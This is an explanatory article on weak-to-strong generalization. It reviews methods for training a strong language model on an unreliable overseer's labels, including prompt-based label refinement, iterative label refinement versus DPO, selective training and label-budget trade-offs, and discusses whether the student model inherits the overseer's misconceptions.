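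Two other changes helped on particular tasks. One was to use a chain of models, in which a weak model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one still, and so on. In chess, several small steps worked better than one big step, but they brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. An error that every model in the chain readily learns would pass through all the steps.

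For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the conversations, without labels showing which answer people preferred. This raised PGR by 10–20%, presumably by making the task more salient. Without labels, this stage can't teach the student their errors. But the second stage is unchanged, so the student still trains on the overseer's mistakes.

### Repairing labels with a prompt

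In-context learning and fine-tuning can also work in sequence, with a prompt producing the labels for training. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, propose the following procedure:

1. Collect a set of questions with the overseer's answers.
2. For each question, put several of the other questions and their weak answers in a prompt, leaving out the overseer's answer to the question itself.
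3. Have the strong model answer the question after this prompt.
4. Fine-tune the strong model on its new answers instead of the overseer's.

In the main test, the overseer was Falcon-7B, a small model told to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne, in a pirate's voice. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a stronger model prompted with other pirate answers, named the right actor, Paul Newman, in the same voice. It copied the style from the prompt but used its own knowledge for the facts.

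Two theorems support the procedure. Both treat an answer as a number and assume that the strong model mixes two concepts, such as a pirate and an ordinary assistant. Under each concept, answers to a question vary around a central value with a small variance, $\tau^2$. The overseer always uses the right concept but adds random noise with a much larger variance, $\sigma^2$.

The first theorem gives a minimum error for fine-tuning directly on the weak labels. If the student follows the labels closely, its error is about $\sigma^2$, because it copies the noise. If training hardly changes the student, the error is about $w_2^2\,\bar\delta^2$, where $w_2$ is the weight it originally gave to the wrong concept and $\bar\delta^2$ is the average squared distance between the two concepts' answers. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning always has one of these problems, but their bound can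 fall close to zero for settings in between, so it doesn't rule out a good compromise. The theorem also assumes that the student fits each question's label separately, so random errors can't average out across questions the way they do when a model learns a general rule.

The second theorem gives a maximum error for training on the repaired labels. It assumes that the strong model treats the examples in its prompt as Bayesian evidence about the concept. With $m$ examples per prompt and $n$ questions, the error is at most

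$$2\tau^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2\left[e^{-m} + \frac{w_2}{w_1}\,e^{-\frac{\Delta_i^2 m}{4(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}} + e^{-\frac{\Delta_i^2 m}{16(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}}\right],$$

where $w_1$ is the original weight of the right concept, $\delta_i^2$ is the squared distance between the concepts' answers to question $i$, and $\Delta_i^2$ is the average of that distance over the examples in the prompt. As the prompt grows, everything in the brackets shrinks towards zero, and the overseer's noise no longer contributes. If $\Delta_i^2$ equals the variance of the weak labels, the slowest term falls by a factor of ten for every 37 examples.

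### What the pirate test found

Somerstep and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on general questions and tested it without any instruction to talk like a pirate. GPT-4 graded the content and the style of each answer from 1 to 10. These are the scores with Falcon as the overseer, on 100-question versions of two tests:

| Labels used for fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | MMLU, content | MMLU, style |
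|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 8.81 | 1.01 | 8.99 | 1.03 |
| Falcon's answers | 4.41 | 7.83 | 5.49 | 6.97 |
| Answers repaired with a prompt | 8.66 | 7.72 | 9.09 | 1.02 |
| Answers after first describing the style | 8.29 | 9.67 | 8.14 | 7.46 |

On TruthfulQA, training on Falcon's answers halved the content score, and repairing the answers first restored nearly all of it while keeping the style. On MMLU, training on the repaired answers preserved the content, but the student did not use the style. Somerstep and colleagues explain this by the large difference between MMLU's exam questions and the training questions. The student also failed to use the style on MMLU after training directly on answers from a Llama 2 model, so repairing the answers was not the only cause.

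In a second task, the overseer explained science by analogy. Fine-tuning on Llama 2's explanations gave a score of 9.28 for the use of analogies. Repairing the labels lowered that score to 2.36 but raised accuracy from 9.42 to 9.92, close to the 9.93 of the model without fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the method failed because giving a good analogy depends on understanding the subject, so the concept is harder to separate from the ability than a pirate's voice is from a fact.

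A variant of the procedure largely fixed both failures. The strong model first describes what the weak answers have in common, then answers each question with that description in its prompt. The analogy score rose to 9.86, with an accuracy of 9.82. An overseer can also read the description before training, and could correct one such as "answer as most people would".

None of these tests used errors that form a consistent concept. Falcon's factual mistakes had nothing to do with being a pirate, so the strong model could learn the pirate voice without the mistakes. When an overseer believes popular myths, the labels also fit the concept "what most people believe", and a long prompt may lead the model to use that concept. Refinement would then remove the overseer's careless mistakes but keep the myths, and fine-tuning would train the student on more consistent examples of them.

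Using fewer examples per prompt might help. In the earlier calculation, with a prior of 100 to 1 for truth, truth was still more likely than the overseer's rule after five labels, but less likely after 20. One could therefore relabel 1,000 claims using many short prompts and fine-tune on the results, so that the student never receives enough of the overseer's labels at once to pick up the rule. But by the second theorem, long prompts are better for random errors. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of error is more common can't tell which length to choose.

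### What refinement leaves behind

A 2025 reply led by the same researcher, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, shows that repaired labels can still be wrong however many questions one relabels. Let $q(k')$ be the share of correct answers that come from concept $k'$, and let $P(k \mid k')$ be the probability that the strong model infers concept $k$ from weak labels produced under $k'$. The share of repaired labels that come from concept $k$ is then

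$$\hat q(k) = \sum_{k'} q(k')\,P(k \mid k').$$

(The full version lets these quantities differ between questions.) Suppose the pirate concept is always right and the strong model infers it from 95% of prompts. Then 5% of the repaired labels come from the wrong concept, and relabelling more questions doesn't change that percentage.

This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the reply considers prompts of a fixed length, while the theorem lets them grow longer. The reply also drops the assumption that the overseer's errors are pure noise. Weak labels may distort a concept in a way that the strong model cannot detect. If the distortion makes the right concept look like another one, the repaired labels can be badly biased. Something similar happens when an overseer has a misconception, and their labels for "what is true" look like labels for "what people believe".

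To show that a better method is possible in principle, the reply describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Sort the strong model's own answers into groups, one for each concept.
2. Do the same for the weak labels, and measure how common each concept is among them.
3. Match each group of weak labels to the most similar group of strong answers.
4. Combine the strong model's version of each concept with the proportions found in the weak labels.

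Under the right conditions, this method approaches the correct answer as the data grow. The main one is that the weak version of each concept is more similar to its own strong version than to any other concept's strong version. A shared misconception could break this condition, since the overseer's idea of truth may be closer to the student's idea of popular belief than to the student's idea of truth.

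In a persona test with GPT-4o-mini, training on weak labels reduced accuracy and refinement failed to transfer the whole style, while a simple version of the new procedure preserved accuracy and transferred the style. This version grouped the strong model's answers and fine-tuned on the group most similar to the weak labels. According to the reply itself, the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, and its GSM8K experiment compared only existing methods. There, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better when trained on refined labels than on weak ones, but worse than when trained on solutions written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o is the stronger model, so its solutions may have taught GPT-3.5-Turbo something new, and part of that gap may therefore not be a failure to elicit existing knowledge.

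### Letting the overseer choose between answers

An overseer who can't write a correct solution may still recognise one. Developers already use this when they train chatbots. They first fine-tune a model on worked answers, called demonstrations, and then train it further on people's choices between pairs of its answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, argue that when the overseer is unreliable, such choices do more good if one uses them to correct the demonstrations. Each round of their method has five steps:

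1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the student on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it was not trained on, so that it can't repeat mistakes it has memorised.
4. Ask the overseer to choose between each new answer and the old one.
5. Replace the old answer where the overseer prefers the new one, starting with the most confident choices and changing at most 15% of the dataset.

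A fresh copy of the base model then trains on the corrected data, so it doesn't inherit errors from the previous round's weights.

The researchers compared this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the answers the overseer chose and penalises it for moving far from where it started. DPO worked well when the choices were always right. With unreliable choices, a small penalty let the model learn the overseer's bad preferences, and a large penalty kept it from unlearning the errors in the demonstrations. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, when a model with 2 billion weights supervised one with 7 billion:

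| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO adjusted for noisy choices | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

The differences here are modest, but refinement also did better on database queries and on following instructions safely, and its gains on GSM8K were larger with a 70-billion-parameter student. Ye and colleagues suggest that the adjusted version of DPO helped little because it assumes errors are random, while small models' errors are systematic.

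Another version of the experiment used human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped wood. The student's answer correctly described the machine learning method, and a worker chose it as the replacement. Over two rounds, refinement kept improving the model, while DPO improved it slowly or levelled off. But the results were most like those from simulations with unreliable demonstrations and reliable choices, so the workers could apparently tell which answer was better. The study therefore tests how the methods handle mistakes made in a hurry more than mistaken beliefs.

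The method depends on the overseer's choices. When the researchers replaced demonstrations with the student's answers without asking anyone, performance fell on every task. Ye and colleagues say the data will improve as long as the overseer picks the better answer more than half the time. That may be true on average but fail for misconceptions. An overseer who believes the Great Wall is visible from space will reject the correct answer every time, and will accept the myth if the student proposes it as a replacement for a correct label. When a claim has only two possible verdicts, choosing between the answers is the same judgement as labelling the claim, so the overseer gets no further chance to notice the mistake. The method is more promising for tasks such as mathematics and code, where an answer contains steps that someone can check.

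### Using weak labels only where the student is unsure

Training a student on the overseer's answer makes little sense if the student already knows the answer. The selective method of Lang and colleagues starts with a separate task that has known correct answers, in their case school science questions. The student answers these questions, and a classifier learns to predict whether the student's answer will be right. On the task with the overseer's unreliable labels, the student trains on its own answer when the predicted chance of being right is above 80%, and on the overseer's label otherwise. The method also shifts each of the overseer's labels towards the labels of similar questions, which have a combined weight of 10%.

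These are the results with GPT-2 as the overseer, in percent. SciQ is about science, and CosmosQA asks for common-sense conclusions from a passage:

| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Selective training | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Fine-tuning on gold labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

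Selective training did best on all three, but unlike plain fine-tuning, it also used gold labels from the science questions. With a stronger overseer, Lang and colleagues also trained the classifier alongside the student without using it to select labels. This alone produced 75% of selective training's improvement over plain fine-tuning on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the additional training, not from avoiding weak labels.

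The classifier also has to work on tasks where nobody can check it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.89 on SciQ after training on the other science questions, but 0.48 on GSM8K. Training it on GSM8K raised that score only to 0.69, and this requires gold labels for the task. An overseer could therefore get no warning about the student's mistakes on the kind of problem that is hard to supervise.

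The method should work well when the overseer has a misconception that the student doesn't share, provided the classifier correctly identifies the student's answer as the better one. If the student shares the misconception, the method can't correct it. Training uses the student's wrong answer if the classifier accepts it, and otherwise uses the overseer's, which is also wrong.

### Buying fewer, better labels

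All these methods take the supply of weak labels as given, but an overseer can sometimes pay for better ones. Mallen and Belrose asked how to divide a budget when a gold label costs \$1 and a weak label costs 10 cents. They fine-tuned Llama 3 first on the weak labels, which came from a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and then on the gold ones. The best division depended on the budget:

- With \$64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, because so few gold labels would not have been enough to train on.
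- With \$256 to \$512, a mixture did best. The weak labels taught the student most of the task, and the gold labels then improved it further.
- With \$1,024 or more, it was best to buy only gold labels.

The prices are invented, but the pattern held for several other prices. Larger models need fewer labels, which favours label quality over quantity. On MMLU questions, GPT-4o-mini reached high accuracy with 16 examples, while 1,024 gold labels did not reliably elicit what the 8-billion-parameter Llama knew.

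Mallen and Belrose also combined prompting with fine-tuning by putting two labelled examples before every question, in both training and testing. With a budget of \$65, this raised average accuracy from 70% to 75%, but the gain was smaller or absent at larger budgets. They suggest that the examples make the task more salient, so the student needs fewer labels to identify it. Prompting alone reached only 58%.

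Using weak rather than gold labels in the prompt made little difference, but the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a lot. The prompt seems to have served mainly to identify the task, much as Min and colleagues proposed in 2022, while the fine-tuning labels determined what the student learned to answer. An overseer with a few trustworthy labels should therefore use them for fine-tuning and put the doubtful ones in the prompt. This advice may not hold for longer prompts full of consistent errors, which can change a model's answers by themselves. Adding examples to the prompt also does nothing to stop fine-tuning from teaching a misconception.

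Gold labels are the only remedy here that can correct a mistake shared by the student and the overseer, because they add information that neither has, but they must cover the mistake. Mallen and Belrose spent the gold budget on the questions where the student was least certain after its weak training. With \$257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. But a student that shares a misconception, or has just learned it from thousands of weak labels, may be certain of it, and this method would then never select those claims for gold labels. A random sample of claims would include some of them.
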